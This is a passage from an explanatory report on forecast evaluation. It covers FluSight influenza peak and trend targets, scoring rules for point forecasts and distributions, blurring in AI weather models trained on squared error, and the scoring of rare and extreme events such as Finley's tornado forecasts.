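for weekly admissions. The same 52 jurisdictions had one peak each. A team could forecast every peak 27 times, but the 1,404 forecasts would still concern only 52 outcomes.

The 5,616 weekly scores overlap too. The rounds cover 30 different weeks, which gives 1,560 observed values, most of which count towards four scores. Errors also tend to be similar in neighbouring weeks and neighbouring states. A model that misses a national surge will probably miss it in many places.

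Peak weeks also cluster across regions. In 2015–16, five of the ten US regions peaked in week 10 of the year and three in week 7. A model that favoured week 10 for reasons unrelated to the regions would have been scored as correct in half of them.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If every pair of n scores has correlation r, their average is only as precise as the average of

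n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent scores. Suppose r is 0.3 for the 52 peaks. They are then worth about three independent peaks. The weekly scores lose a great deal as well. With an average correlation of just 0.05, all 5,616 are worth about 20. These correlations are only illustrative, but they show why an evaluator should not treat the weekly scores as 108 times as much evidence as the peaks, or treat either number as a sample size.

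Team rankings on seasonal quantities can be unstable, as the dengue project showed. Its teams forecast four past seasons, then another four with the same models, and the leading team changed in five of the six combinations of quantity and city.

The target that is harder to forecast can change from one season to the next, so difficulty is hard to judge from so few seasons. McGowan and colleagues rescored the 2015–16 forecasts by the previous year's rules and found that, compared with 2014–15, median skill had fallen from 0.25 to 0.02 on peak week and risen from 0.02 to 0.22 on peak intensity. The likely reason is that the 2014–15 season was unusually intense and the 2015–16 season unusually late.

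The same shortage affects historical baselines. According to slides from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026), 23% of US influenza seasons before the COVID-19 pandemic peaked in November or December. Three of the five seasons since the pandemic have peaked in December. Early peaks may have become more common, but five seasons are too few to be confident. A baseline for peak week will therefore depend heavily on whether it includes the older seasons.

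A whole-season outlook gives an evaluator even less evidence, because it produces one national result a year. The CDC's outlook for the 2025–26 respiratory season was right about the overall peak, but individual diseases differed from what the agency had expected. Opposite errors can cancel in a combined figure, as they can in a season total. A combined figure would be useful to a hospital whose beds can take any respiratory patient, but less useful to a pharmacist ordering influenza antivirals.

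### Deciding when the peak was

An evaluator can score a forecast of next week's admissions soon after that week ends. The peak is certain only once the season is over, because a later week may be higher and agencies may revise earlier numbers. Sometimes the peak is unclear even then, and Johansson and colleagues left one season's peak in Iquitos unscored because they could not identify a distinct one.

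FluSight has used different rules for tied peaks. In 2015–16, one region reached its highest value in both week 8 and week 11. The evaluators accepted both weeks, plus the week on either side of each, so a model received credit for any probability it had placed on weeks 7 to 12. Under the 2025–26 rules, a jurisdiction with tied peaks would not count. The CDC expected ties in hospital admissions to be rare.

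A larger problem is that forecasting the peak becomes easy once it has passed. The CDC asked teams to keep submitting peak forecasts until the end of the season, and suggested that they could assign a probability of 1 to the highest week so far. In the 2025–26 season, national influenza activity peaked in late December, so about 20 of the 27 rounds came after the peak.

Suppose one model gives the true peak week a probability of 30% in each of the seven rounds before the peak, and another gives it 10%. Both give it 100% in the 20 rounds afterward. Their skills are 0.30 and 0.10 over the first seven rounds, but 0.73 and 0.55 over all 27. The second model now looks respectable, but most of its score comes from rounds in which the peak week was already known.

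Evaluators can limit this by closing the scoring window. In 2015–16, McGowan and colleagues stopped scoring onset six weeks after it happened, and the peak one week after illness fell below the threshold for the rest of the season. This still left many late forecasts in the average. In the region covering the mid-Atlantic states, the window stayed open until eight weeks after the peak.

There is a reasonable case for scoring some peak forecasts made at or after the peak. Surveillance data arrive one to two weeks late and are then revised, so officials can't immediately tell whether a fall in cases is the end of the surge. In the week of the 2015–16 national peak, only 36% of the models gave that week a probability above one half. Recognising a peak as it happens takes some skill, and McGowan and colleagues argue that it also helps officials, but it is different from warning them a month ahead.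 Farrow and colleagues separated the two by reporting accuracy by the number of weeks before or after the peak, which is more informative than any single cutoff.

### From clinic visits to hospital admissions

Until the pandemic, FluSight's main challenges asked teams to forecast doctor visits for influenza-like illness. Many of those patients did not have influenza, since other infections also cause fever and a cough. Lutz and colleagues describe a hospitalisation pilot, begun in 2017–18, as a way to forecast confirmed influenza instead. Hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza became the main target in 2021–22. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers six seasons of forecasts for influenza-like illness and four for hospital admissions.

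Admissions are more directly relevant to hospitals' decisions about beds and staff, but their record is much shorter. ILINet's data go back to 1997–98, whereas the admissions data that the CDC offered teams for 2025–26 began in 2020–21. Forecasters therefore had fewer past seasons to learn from, and evaluators had fewer from which to build a baseline. Moving from percentages to counts also gives populous states more influence on average errors, unless the evaluator rescales the errors.

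By 2025–26 the CDC had largely reversed the priorities of the first challenge. The primary target was weekly admissions, followed in descending order of importance by the weekly proportion of emergency department visits due to influenza, the trend category, the peak week and the peak height. Every target was optional. Although the CDC ranked the two peak targets last, it still described them as "actionable and intuitive" for public health officials.

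Emergency visits were a new target that season. The CDC said it collected these forecasts partly so it could switch its public communications to them if data availability or forecast performance changed. Choosing a target can therefore be partly a precaution against losing a data source. The CDC's current description of its influenza forecasting still covers both admissions and emergency visits. In one week in mid-November 2026, 36 groups contributed 46 forecasts to the admissions ensemble.

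For the trend target, forecasters give a probability for each of the five categories. To find the correct category, evaluators use the final data and subtract the admission rate in the last week before the forecast round from the rate in the target week. The cutoffs between categories depend on the horizon but are the same for every state. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* describes how researchers derived such cutoffs from past week-to-week changes. When they applied their cutoffs to the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons, they found similar numbers of stable weeks in both, but more large increases and decreases in 2022–23.

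As an exception, any change of fewer than 10 admissions counts as stable. In a state of 600,000 people, nine more admissions is a rise of 1.5 per 100,000, and the correct answer is "stable". The same rise per capita in a state of 30 million means 450 more admissions, which may well count as an increase. The exception prevents a few admissions from being scored as a trend, but it also makes "stable" more likely to be correct in small states.

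Scoring direction would change the ranking of the three imaginary systems from the start of this report. System B forecasts half the true admissions every week but gets the direction of all six week-to-week changes right. System A, whose curve is a week late, gets five right and misses the turn at the peak. System C forecasts no change and gets none right. B might be good enough for an official deciding whether to open or close a ward, provided they already know how full the hospital is. B would do less well if changes were scored by size category, because halving a large increase may move it into the category for ordinary increases.

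Categories also exaggerate small errors near a cutoff, because a forecast that is almost exactly right can fall in the wrong category while a much worse one falls in the correct category. Asking for probabilities reduces this problem, since a forecaster who expects a change close to the cutoff can split the probability between the two categories.

### Accuracy near turning points

Weekly scores also have a weakness, because many weeks are easy to forecast. McGowan and colleagues found that weekly forecasts were generally most accurate early and late in the season, when illness was low and changed little. They were least accurate around the peak, when they would probably have been most useful. Farrow and colleagues saw the same pattern in the crowd's forecasts. Those made two, three and four weeks ahead were each least accurate when the week being forecast was at or near the peak.

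Ensembles share this weakness, although they do well on average. In 2015–16, the FluSight ensemble led on none of the seven national targets but never ranked below sixth against the 14 models. In the dengue project, a similar ensemble was the only forecast to beat an even spread of probability on every quantity. The *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* ranked the ensemble second on weekly hospital admissions in the first season and fifth in the next. The ensemble's accuracy fell during periods of rapid change, and the CDC now warns that ensembles "may not reliably predict rapid changes in disease trends".

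Averaging helps explain this. Suppose a state has 90 admissions this week. Half the models forecast a continued rise, to 120, and half forecast a fall to 60. The average is 90, a forecast of no change, which none of the models made. If admissions fall to 60, half the models are right, but the ensemble's central forecast is 30 too high.

This isn't a reason for officials to drop the ensemble near a peak, because most of the individual models also became less accurate in periods of rapid change, and nobody knows beforehand which half will be right. But a good average score over a season is poor evidence that a system can predict a turning point. Ben-Nun and colleagues suggest that forecasting competitions could give more weight to the periods in which incidence varies most. If organisers based those weights on past seasons, the quiet weeks in November and May would count for less, and teams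 would know before they started that the middle of the season mattered more.

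## Asking for a single number, an interval or a full distribution

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a state is equally likely to have 60 or 120 admissions next week. If an evaluator asks for a single number, the forecaster might answer 90, the average, or pick either 60 or 120. An interval from 60 to 120 would show that the forecaster is unsure, but it would take a full set of probabilities to show that they think 90 is unlikely.

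The form of the answer therefore determines how much of a forecaster's belief the evaluator can see, and it also affects which forecaster scores best. Forecasters who have to reduce a belief to one number need to know how the evaluator will score it, and evaluators often don't tell them.

### One belief, three best answers

Suppose a forecaster believes that next month's admissions follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 100 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. Admissions then have about a two-thirds chance of falling between 37 and 272, and a small chance of being much higher. The table shows the average errors the forecaster should expect from three possible answers if this belief is correct.

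| Answer | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 251 | 132 | 68% |
| 100 | 226 | 113 | 113% |
| 165 | 216 | 126 | 197% |

Each answer is the best possible for one of the columns. Squared error is lowest at the mean, which is 165 because a few very large outcomes pull it up. Absolute error is lowest at the median. Raising an answer by 1 reduces the error by 1 whenever the outcome is higher and increases it by 1 whenever the outcome is lower, so the best answer is the one the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below.

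Percentage error divides each error by the outcome, so errors on small outcomes count for more. The best answer is the median after weighting every outcome y by 1/y, which is 37 for this belief. Even an answer of 0 beats the ordinary median and the mean, because its error is always 100% and their expected errors are higher.

The mean, the median and this weighted median are functionals, which are features of a probability distribution that a point forecast can report. An evaluator who chooses a score also chooses a functional, whether or not the forecasters know it.

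*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows how badly a mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can mislead. It simulates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compares three forecasters. A "statistician", who knew the process that generated the data, forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist won narrowly on absolute error (0.96 to 0.97) and by a wide margin on percentage error, and the optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast instead of the outcome.

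Gneiting then added a forecaster who had the same knowledge as the statistician but reported the best number for each score. This forecaster tied with the statistician on squared error and beat everyone on the other three scores. The statistician had therefore lost on those three by reporting the wrong functional.

A company that ranks its demand forecasters by percentage error favours those who forecast too low. The measure is popular. Gneiting cites four surveys of businesses and other organisations, and in the three most recent, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

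### Matching the score to the request

Gneiting recommends that evaluators either announce the score in advance or name the functional they want and use a score that is consistent for it. A score S is consistent for a functional if, whatever the forecaster's distribution, reporting the functional t gives an expected score at least as good as any other answer x:

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

Here Y is the uncertain outcome, and the expectation uses the forecaster's own distribution. The score is strictly consistent if no other answer does equally well.

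Usually many scores are consistent for the same functional. For the median, the evaluator can apply any increasing function to the forecast and the outcome before taking the absolute difference. The absolute difference between logarithms is one example. It treats a forecast of half the outcome and a forecast of twice the outcome as equally bad, and the best answer in the lognormal example is still 100. An evaluator who wants to compare errors in proportion to size can therefore use this instead of percentage error, without rewarding forecasts that are too low. (If some outcomes are 0, adding 1 to everything before taking logarithms avoids the problem of log 0.)

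Switching to a log scale causes more trouble when the evaluator asks for the mean. Squaring the difference between logarithms moves the best answer from 165 to 100, so a forecaster who reports the mean, as asked, no longer gets the best expected score.

Contests often use several scores at once. Gneiting has no objection if all of them are consistent for the same functional. If they aren't, teams should be able to submit a different number for each. An evaluator who has collected full distributions can derive these numbers for them, using the mean of each distribution for squared error and the median for absolute error.

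### A quantity that no score can elicit

A functional is elicitable if at least one score is strictly consistent for it. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but some useful quantities are not.

Health officials might want to know the average number of admissions in the worst 10% of outcomes. This would be more informative about a disaster than the 90% quantile, which only marks where the worst 10% begins. Banks use the same kind of average for their losses and call it expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable, and Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a short proof of the general test it fails.

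Suppose one model forecasts exactly 200 admissions, and another forecasts a 5% chance of 400 and a 95% chance of none. The worst 10% of outcomes average 200 under both. Now suppose some score made 200 the uniquely best answer under each model. If a forecaster gives each model a 50% chance of being right, the expected score for any answer is the average of its expected scores under the two models, so 200 must be the best answer for this forecaster too. But the worst 10% of this forecaster's outcomes consist of a 2.5% chance of 400 and a 7.5% chance of 200, which average 250. So no score can make the average of the worst 10% the uniquely best answer in all three cases.

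An evaluator who wants this average can still ask forecasters to report it along with the quantile, because statisticians have since found scores for the two together. The evaluator can also ask for the full distribution and score that.

### Three scores for distributions

The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability p that the forecast gave to what happened:

log score = −ln p

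(Many epidemic studies leave out the minus sign, so that higher is better.)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the outcome y. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For any threshold x, the squared term is the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will be at or below x. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds.

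Suppose 40 patients arrive. Forecast A had given an 80% chance of 10 patients arriving and a 20% chance of 40. Forecast B had given a 90% chance of 30 patients arriving and a 10% chance of 40.

- The log score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for A and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for B, so A wins.
- For thresholds between 10 and 40, A gave an 80% chance that the outcome would be at or below the threshold. It was above, so the Brier score is 0.64 over a range of 30, and the CRPS is 19.2. B has a Brier score of 0.81, but only between 30 and 40, so its CRPS is 8.1, and B wins.

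A gave twice as much probability to the exact outcome, but most of B's probability was close to it. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the Brier score is 1 at every threshold between that number and the outcome, and the CRPS equals the absolute error. An evaluator can therefore compare point forecasts and distributions on the same scale.

Forecast hubs often collect intervals, and then neither formula applies directly. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the alternative that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

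IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

where the distance is 0 if the outcome falls inside. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast of patient arrivals has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 50 to 200. If 120 patients arrive, both intervals contain the outcome, and the weighted interval score (WIS) is (10 + 12.5 + 7.5)/2.5 = 12. If 220 arrive, it is (60 + 102.5 + 27.5)/2.5 = 76. The width of the intervals accounts for 8 of those 76 points, and forecasting too low accounts for the other 68. Bracher and colleagues recommend splitting the score this way because it shows whether a model was vague or wrong, and in which direction.

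A forecaster can't reliably improve this score just by widening the intervals. If the upper end of the 90% interval were 240 instead of 200, the WIS would improve from 76 to 68.8 in the week with 220 patients but worsen from 12 to 12.8 in the week with 120.

| Score | What forecasters must submit | What makes the score worse |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | Probability of each category, or a full density | Low probability on the outcome, however close the rest was |
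| CRPS | A full distribution, or many samples from it | Probability far from the outcome |
| WIS | A median and a set of intervals | Wide intervals, and outcomes outside them |

With many evenly spaced intervals, the weighted interval score (WIS) approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The COVID-19 hub used 11 intervals, the widest covering 98%. Two forecasters who agree on every quantile up to the 99% one therefore get the same WIS, even if one expects twice as many patients as the other in the worst week in a thousand. Scoring that difference requires asking forecasters for more of the tail.

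### When the log score and the WIS disagree

The log score and the WIS differ most when the outcome is far from what all the forecasts predicted. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of an outcome that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. Lower is better on both scores. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because its wider spread left a little more probability at 190, but the second gets a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9).

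For a hospital, the higher forecast was probably more useful. A manager who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds ready instead of the other forecast's 118, though both were far too few. Bracher and colleagues accept that the log score may be better when one badly misguided forecast would do serious harm, since it severely penalises a forecaster for treating what happened as almost impossible.

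A forecast that gave the outcome no probability gets an infinitely bad log score, which permanently ruins the forecaster's average. FluSight's organisers capped the penalty at 10, a step the CRPS and the WIS don't need, but the cap made the log score improper, so a forecaster could sometimes score better by misreporting their beliefs.

### Why weekly distributions don't determine the peak

Even a perfect distribution for every week can leave out what a hospital most wants to know, such as which week will have more admissions. Suppose the forecast for week 1 is 40 or 80 admissions with equal probability, and the forecast for week 2 is 50 or 90 with equal probability. These forecasts don't determine how likely week 2 is to have more admissions than week 1, because they don't specify how admissions in the two weeks are related.

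If a forecast gives equal chances to 40 and 80 in week 1, and to 50 and 90 in week 2, the probability that week 2 is the peak depends on how the weeks are linked. If a high first week means a high second week, the possible curves are 40 then 50, or 80 then 90, and week 2 is certain to be the peak. If a high first week means a low second week, the curves are 40 then 90, or 80 then 50, and each week has a 50% chance. If the weeks are independent, week 2 has a 75% chance. The distribution for each week is the same in all three cases, so scoring each week separately cannot distinguish them. An evaluator needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of weekly values.

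The height of the peak has the same problem. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an imaginary island whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Their simulated epidemics all have the same shape and peak at more than 4,000 cases, but on different dates. On any one date, most of the simulations are not at their peak. The epidemiologists summarise the simulations with percentiles computed separately for each date, and the islanders therefore prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 cases.

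The researchers found the same effect in real projections of hospital admissions they had helped make for Denmark in 2020. In a worst-case scenario in which Danes stopped social distancing, 67% of the simulated curves peaked above the 75th percentile for the day of their peak. In two milder scenarios, the figures were 54% and 38%. A planner who took the 75th percentile as a cautious estimate of the peak would have been too optimistic about most of the worst-case curves.

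Juul and colleagues suggest counting whole curves instead. If half the simulated curves have at least 300 new patients a day for at least 20 days in a row, the estimated probability of that event is 50%. In the worst-case Danish scenario, fewer than 1% of the curves had at least 400 new patients a day for 40 days in a row. Nobody could work out these probabilities from daily percentiles, however many the modellers published.

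### Collecting and scoring trajectories

Forecasters can submit a joint distribution as a set of sample trajectories, each showing one possible course of the epidemic. The hubverse documentation page *Model output* explains that means, quantiles and category probabilities each describe a single combination of place and date, whereas samples can also show how outcomes at different places and dates depend on each other. The hub has to specify which of these dependencies the samples should capture, and the options in *Model output* include samples that are joint across weeks, places, both or neither. An evaluator interested in the peak needs samples that are joint across weeks, while one interested in whether neighbouring states could lend each other beds needs samples that are joint across places.

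US hubs still rely mainly on quantiles. CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* accepts trajectories of weekly admissions only as an optional addition. FluSight would still need its separate peak targets early in the season, because trajectories covering only the next few weeks would not reach a peak two months away. The *RSV forecast hub* (respiratory syncytial virus) also requires quantiles for admissions and makes trajectories optional, but its organisers are considering ensembles built from samples.

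The usual score for trajectories is the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the observed curve, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two curves, each treated as a point with one coordinate per week. The first term is the average distance between the forecast trajectories and the observed curve. The second term gives credit for the spread of the trajectories, so a forecaster has no reason to hide uncertainty by bunching them together. For a single week, the formula gives the CRPS.

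Suppose that 80 patients arrive in week 1 of the example and 90 in week 2.

| Link between the weeks | Chance that week 2 is the peak | CRPS in each week | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high or both low | 100% | 10 | 14.1 |
| Independent | 75% | 10 | 17.1 |
| One high, one low | 50% | 10 | 25.9 |

The CRPS gives the forecasts the same score, but the energy score ranks them by how much probability they gave to two high weeks in a row. If the outcome had been 40 and then 90, the order would be reversed. An evaluator who cares only about the peak could more directly take the highest week in each trajectory and score the resulting distribution of peak weeks.

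Forecasts collected as trajectories aren't always scored as trajectories. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hub where teams estimate what share of infections each variant of the COVID-19 virus accounts for. A full submission has 100 samples, and each sample can cover 42 days and every state. The hub applies the energy score separately to each day and place, so the score measures how well a team predicts the combination of variants on a given day, but not whether the variants rise and fall realistically over time. A team that shuffled its samples at random from one day to the next would get essentially the same score.

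The hub also has to convert the teams' answers before it can score them. It can observe only the variants in the samples that laboratories sequence, not the true shares. If a state sequences three samples in a day, the observed share can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1. The hub therefore waits until it knows how many samples there were, simulates 100 sets of that size from each of a team's 100 answers, and compares the 10,000 simulated results with the real counts. This means teams need to forecast only the shares, not the number of samples.

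Three of the hub's five individual models submitted only means, which the energy score doesn't suit. MacArthur and colleagues scored the means with a version of the Brier score to include these models. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026) uses the same two scores. Requiring a more detailed format gives the evaluator more information about each model but can reduce the number of models to compare.

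### Why AI weather models blur their forecasts

For AI weather models, the choice of functional matters during training as well as evaluation. Developers have typically trained single-forecast models to minimise squared error, so these models learn to approximate the mean of the possible outcomes. If a storm could be in any of several places, the mean is a weak, wide storm covering all of them.

By the formula given earlier, for an outcome with a variance of 1, expected squared error is lowest when the amplitude of the forecast's swings, σ, equals the forecast's correlation with the outcome, ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a forecast with realistic swings (σ = 1) has an error of 1.0, the same as always forecasting the average. Halving the swings lowers the error to 0.75. A model can therefore reduce the double penalty for a misplaced storm by forecasting a weaker storm.

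Subich and colleagues analysed this separately for weather patterns of different sizes. Large patterns are quite predictable, so ρ is close to 1 and the model keeps them at nearly full strength. Small patterns are harder to predict, especially several days ahead, so the model flattens them. They also found that models learn to smooth small patterns faster than they learn to predict them.

Their remedy starts by rewriting the squared error for patterns of one size as

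(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The first term is the error in amplitude. The second comes from imperfect correlation, and a model can reduce it just by lowering σ. Subich and colleagues replace the σ in the second term with the larger of σ² and 1, so that weakening the forecast no longer reduces it. At a correlation of 0.5, the full-strength forecast still has an error of 1.0, but the half-strength forecast's error rises from 0.75 to 1.25. They apply this change separately at each scale, because otherwise a model could make up for missing small storms by exaggerating large ones.

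They then used the modified loss to retrain GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. This took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train similar models from scratch. They report that the finest scale at which the model was realistic improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is the scale at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variability, and the second is the scale at which the retrained model's longer forecasts began to have too much variability.

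The forecasts of tropical cyclones are easier to interpret. In September 2022, both versions predicted Hurricane Ian's position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Over that summer, the two versions had equivalent errors in cyclone position. The original increasingly forecast cyclones that were too weak, a problem the retrained model largely avoided. An evaluator who scored only position would have found no difference between them.

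Other AI weather models blur their forecasts as GraphCast does. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten models and found that all those trained on squared error lost variability at small scales. At some horizons, the models also ranked differently by squared error than by correlation. This may be because halving a forecast's swings changes its squared error but not its correlation with the outcome.

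### Scoring a point or its neighbourhood

An evaluator can also relax the requirement that a forecast be right at an exact location. Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models*, tested this on an experimental model that forecasts British weather on a grid with points 1.5 km apart. The model comes from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained two versions with the same architecture, one on squared error and the other on a loss like that of Subich and colleagues, except that it also accounts for where each pattern is.

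They ran forecasts for all of 2023 and scored them against weather station observations in two ways. The first was the squared error at the station itself. The second was the CRPS, which they computed by treating the grid points around the station as an ensemble of forecasts. The largest neighbourhood was 11 by 11 grid points, or about 15 km across.

The two scores ranked the models differently. The version trained on squared error generally had slightly lower error at the station, particularly for rain, while the other generally had the better neighbourhood score, most clearly for wind. Neither result is surprising, since training on squared error should reduce squared error. A smooth forecast also has nearly the same value at every point in a neighbourhood, so its CRPS is close to its absolute error and it gets little credit for uncertainty.

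The differences in both scores were small. Chappell and colleagues also caution that a better neighbourhood score doesn't prove the model had the right storm in slightly the wrong place, since the improvement could also come from a smaller local bias or more realistic intensity. The evidence on heavy rain is stronger. The new version's distribution of rain amounts was closer to the real one, and one day ahead it was generally better at forecasting how much of an area would have rain above a given threshold. Both versions still underestimated the heaviest rain.

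For flood warnings, the sharper forecast is probably more useful, because heavy rain a few kilometres away may be reason enough to prepare. But its small-scale details are partly guesses, and someone who wants the lowest expected squared error at one station should prefer the smoother forecast. With an ensemble of sharp forecasts, users could average the members for a smoother forecast and still see what each possible storm looks like.

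### When a single number is enough

Gneiting thinks forecasts should ideally be distributions, but accepts that decisions, markets, reporting rules and public communication often require one number. Asking for a point forecast is reasonable when the evaluator knows which number the user needs. The hospital stocking a drug in the earlier example needs only the 90% quantile of demand, which is 360 doses under the lognormal belief, far above all three answers in the first table.

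The mean is the right number to ask for when someone will add up the forecasts. If two regions each have a mean of 165, the mean of their total is 330, whether or not their epidemics are linked. Medians don't add up this way. The two regions' medians of 100 sum to 200, but the median of the total is higher than 200 if the regions are independent. A national agency that adds up its regions' medians will therefore tend to plan for too few patients.

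In either case, the evaluator should name the functional in the request. "How many admissions do you expect?" could refer to the mean, the median or the most likely number, which are 165, 100 and 37 for the same lognormal belief. "Give the number that admissions have a 10% chance of exceeding" has only one correct answer for that belief, and the evaluator can score the answer with the quantile score.

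## Scoring rare and extreme events

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions would favour tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) presents his results in a two-by-two table.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
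|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

The table contains 28 hits (tornadoes that Finley forecast), 23 misses (tornadoes he didn't forecast) and 72 false alarms (forecasts of tornadoes that didn't come). He forecast 100 tornadoes and 51 occurred, so his frequency bias, the ratio of forecasts to occurrences, was 1.96.

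Percent correct weights a miss and a false alarm equally. Finley's forecasts produced 28 fewer misses than never forecasting a tornado would have, but 72 more false alarms. They were worth having if a miss did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely for tornadoes.

Finley's critics soon proposed other measures, including two that give a score of 0 to someone who never forecasts a tornado. Gilbert divided the hits by the number of occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 28/123, or 0.23. He also had a version that corrected for lucky hits. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm, which gives 0.55 − 0.03, or 0.52.

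These measures can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose Finley had forecast 500 more tornadoes and 15 of them had occurred. Peirce's measure would have risen to 0.64, while Gilbert's would have fallen to 0.07. Peirce's measure divides the false alarms by the large number of occasions without a tornado, so each one barely lowers the score. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, explains that Peirce's measure approaches the hit rate when events are rare.

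### The forecaster's dilemma

Because quiet days dominate the average score, an evaluator may score only the days when something extreme happened. The public often judges forecasters the same way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn people of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309. The scientists were later acquitted.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that this kind of selection can make the best possible forecaster look worse than a deliberately bad one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. The outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, and two-thirds of their variance was unpredictable. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. An "extremist" knew it too but added 2.5 to every forecast. A third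 forecaster always gave the long-run average of 0.

| | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores best on the extremes, even though it is by far the worst forecaster overall. An outcome usually reaches the top 5% partly because its unpredictable part was large by chance, so even perfect forecasts for these outcomes average only about 0.7, while the outcomes themselves average about 2.1. The extremist's forecasts for them average about 3.2, which is slightly closer to the outcomes.

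A forecast that was too low before a disaster is weak evidence of a bad forecaster. The same applies in business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and only then asks whether anyone had forecast the demand. It also points out that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the risk every time, because nobody checks their false alarms.

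Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this bias, but forecasters may still be able to exploit the selection rule. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to know whether its expensive System B beats its automated System A at forecasting heavy rain, meaning at least 20 mm in an hour. B's operators see A's forecast before they issue their own. If the agency scores only the hours for which at least one system forecast heavy rain, they can get an hour scored by forecasting exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast, even if their honest forecast is lower. If the agency scores only the hours for which A forecast heavy rain, B's operators can't influence the selection, but A's developers could avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

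### Scores that keep the quiet days

Taggart's solution is to score every case but count only the part of the error that concerns extreme values. Let t be the threshold for an extreme, x the forecast and y the outcome. The table compares his threshold-weighted squared error with the outcome-weighted squared error, which averages the ordinary squared error over only the cases where an extreme happened.

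| | Outcome-weighted | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | (x − y)² | (x − y)² |
| Miss | (x − y)² | (y − t)² |
| False alarm | Not counted | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Extreme neither forecast nor observed | Not counted | 0 |

Suppose a town's record high is 35°C. If the forecast is 33°C and the temperature reaches 37°C, the miss adds 4 to the threshold-weighted score. If the forecast is 37°C and the temperature reaches only 33°C, the false alarm adds 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases.

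The false alarm counts three times as much as the miss because of the losses built into squared error. Taggart shows that the threshold-weighted score averages regret over users who each act when the forecast exceeds their own threshold, leaving out users with thresholds below t. Under squared error, a user who makes the wrong decision loses in proportion to the distance between their threshold and the outcome. In both cases, users with thresholds between 35°C and 37°C decide wrongly. After the false alarm, the outcome is 2 to 4 degrees from their thresholds, an average of 3. After the miss, it is 0 to 2 degrees away, an average of 1. The ratio comes from the mathematics of scoring forecasts of the mean, not from the damage heatwaves do.

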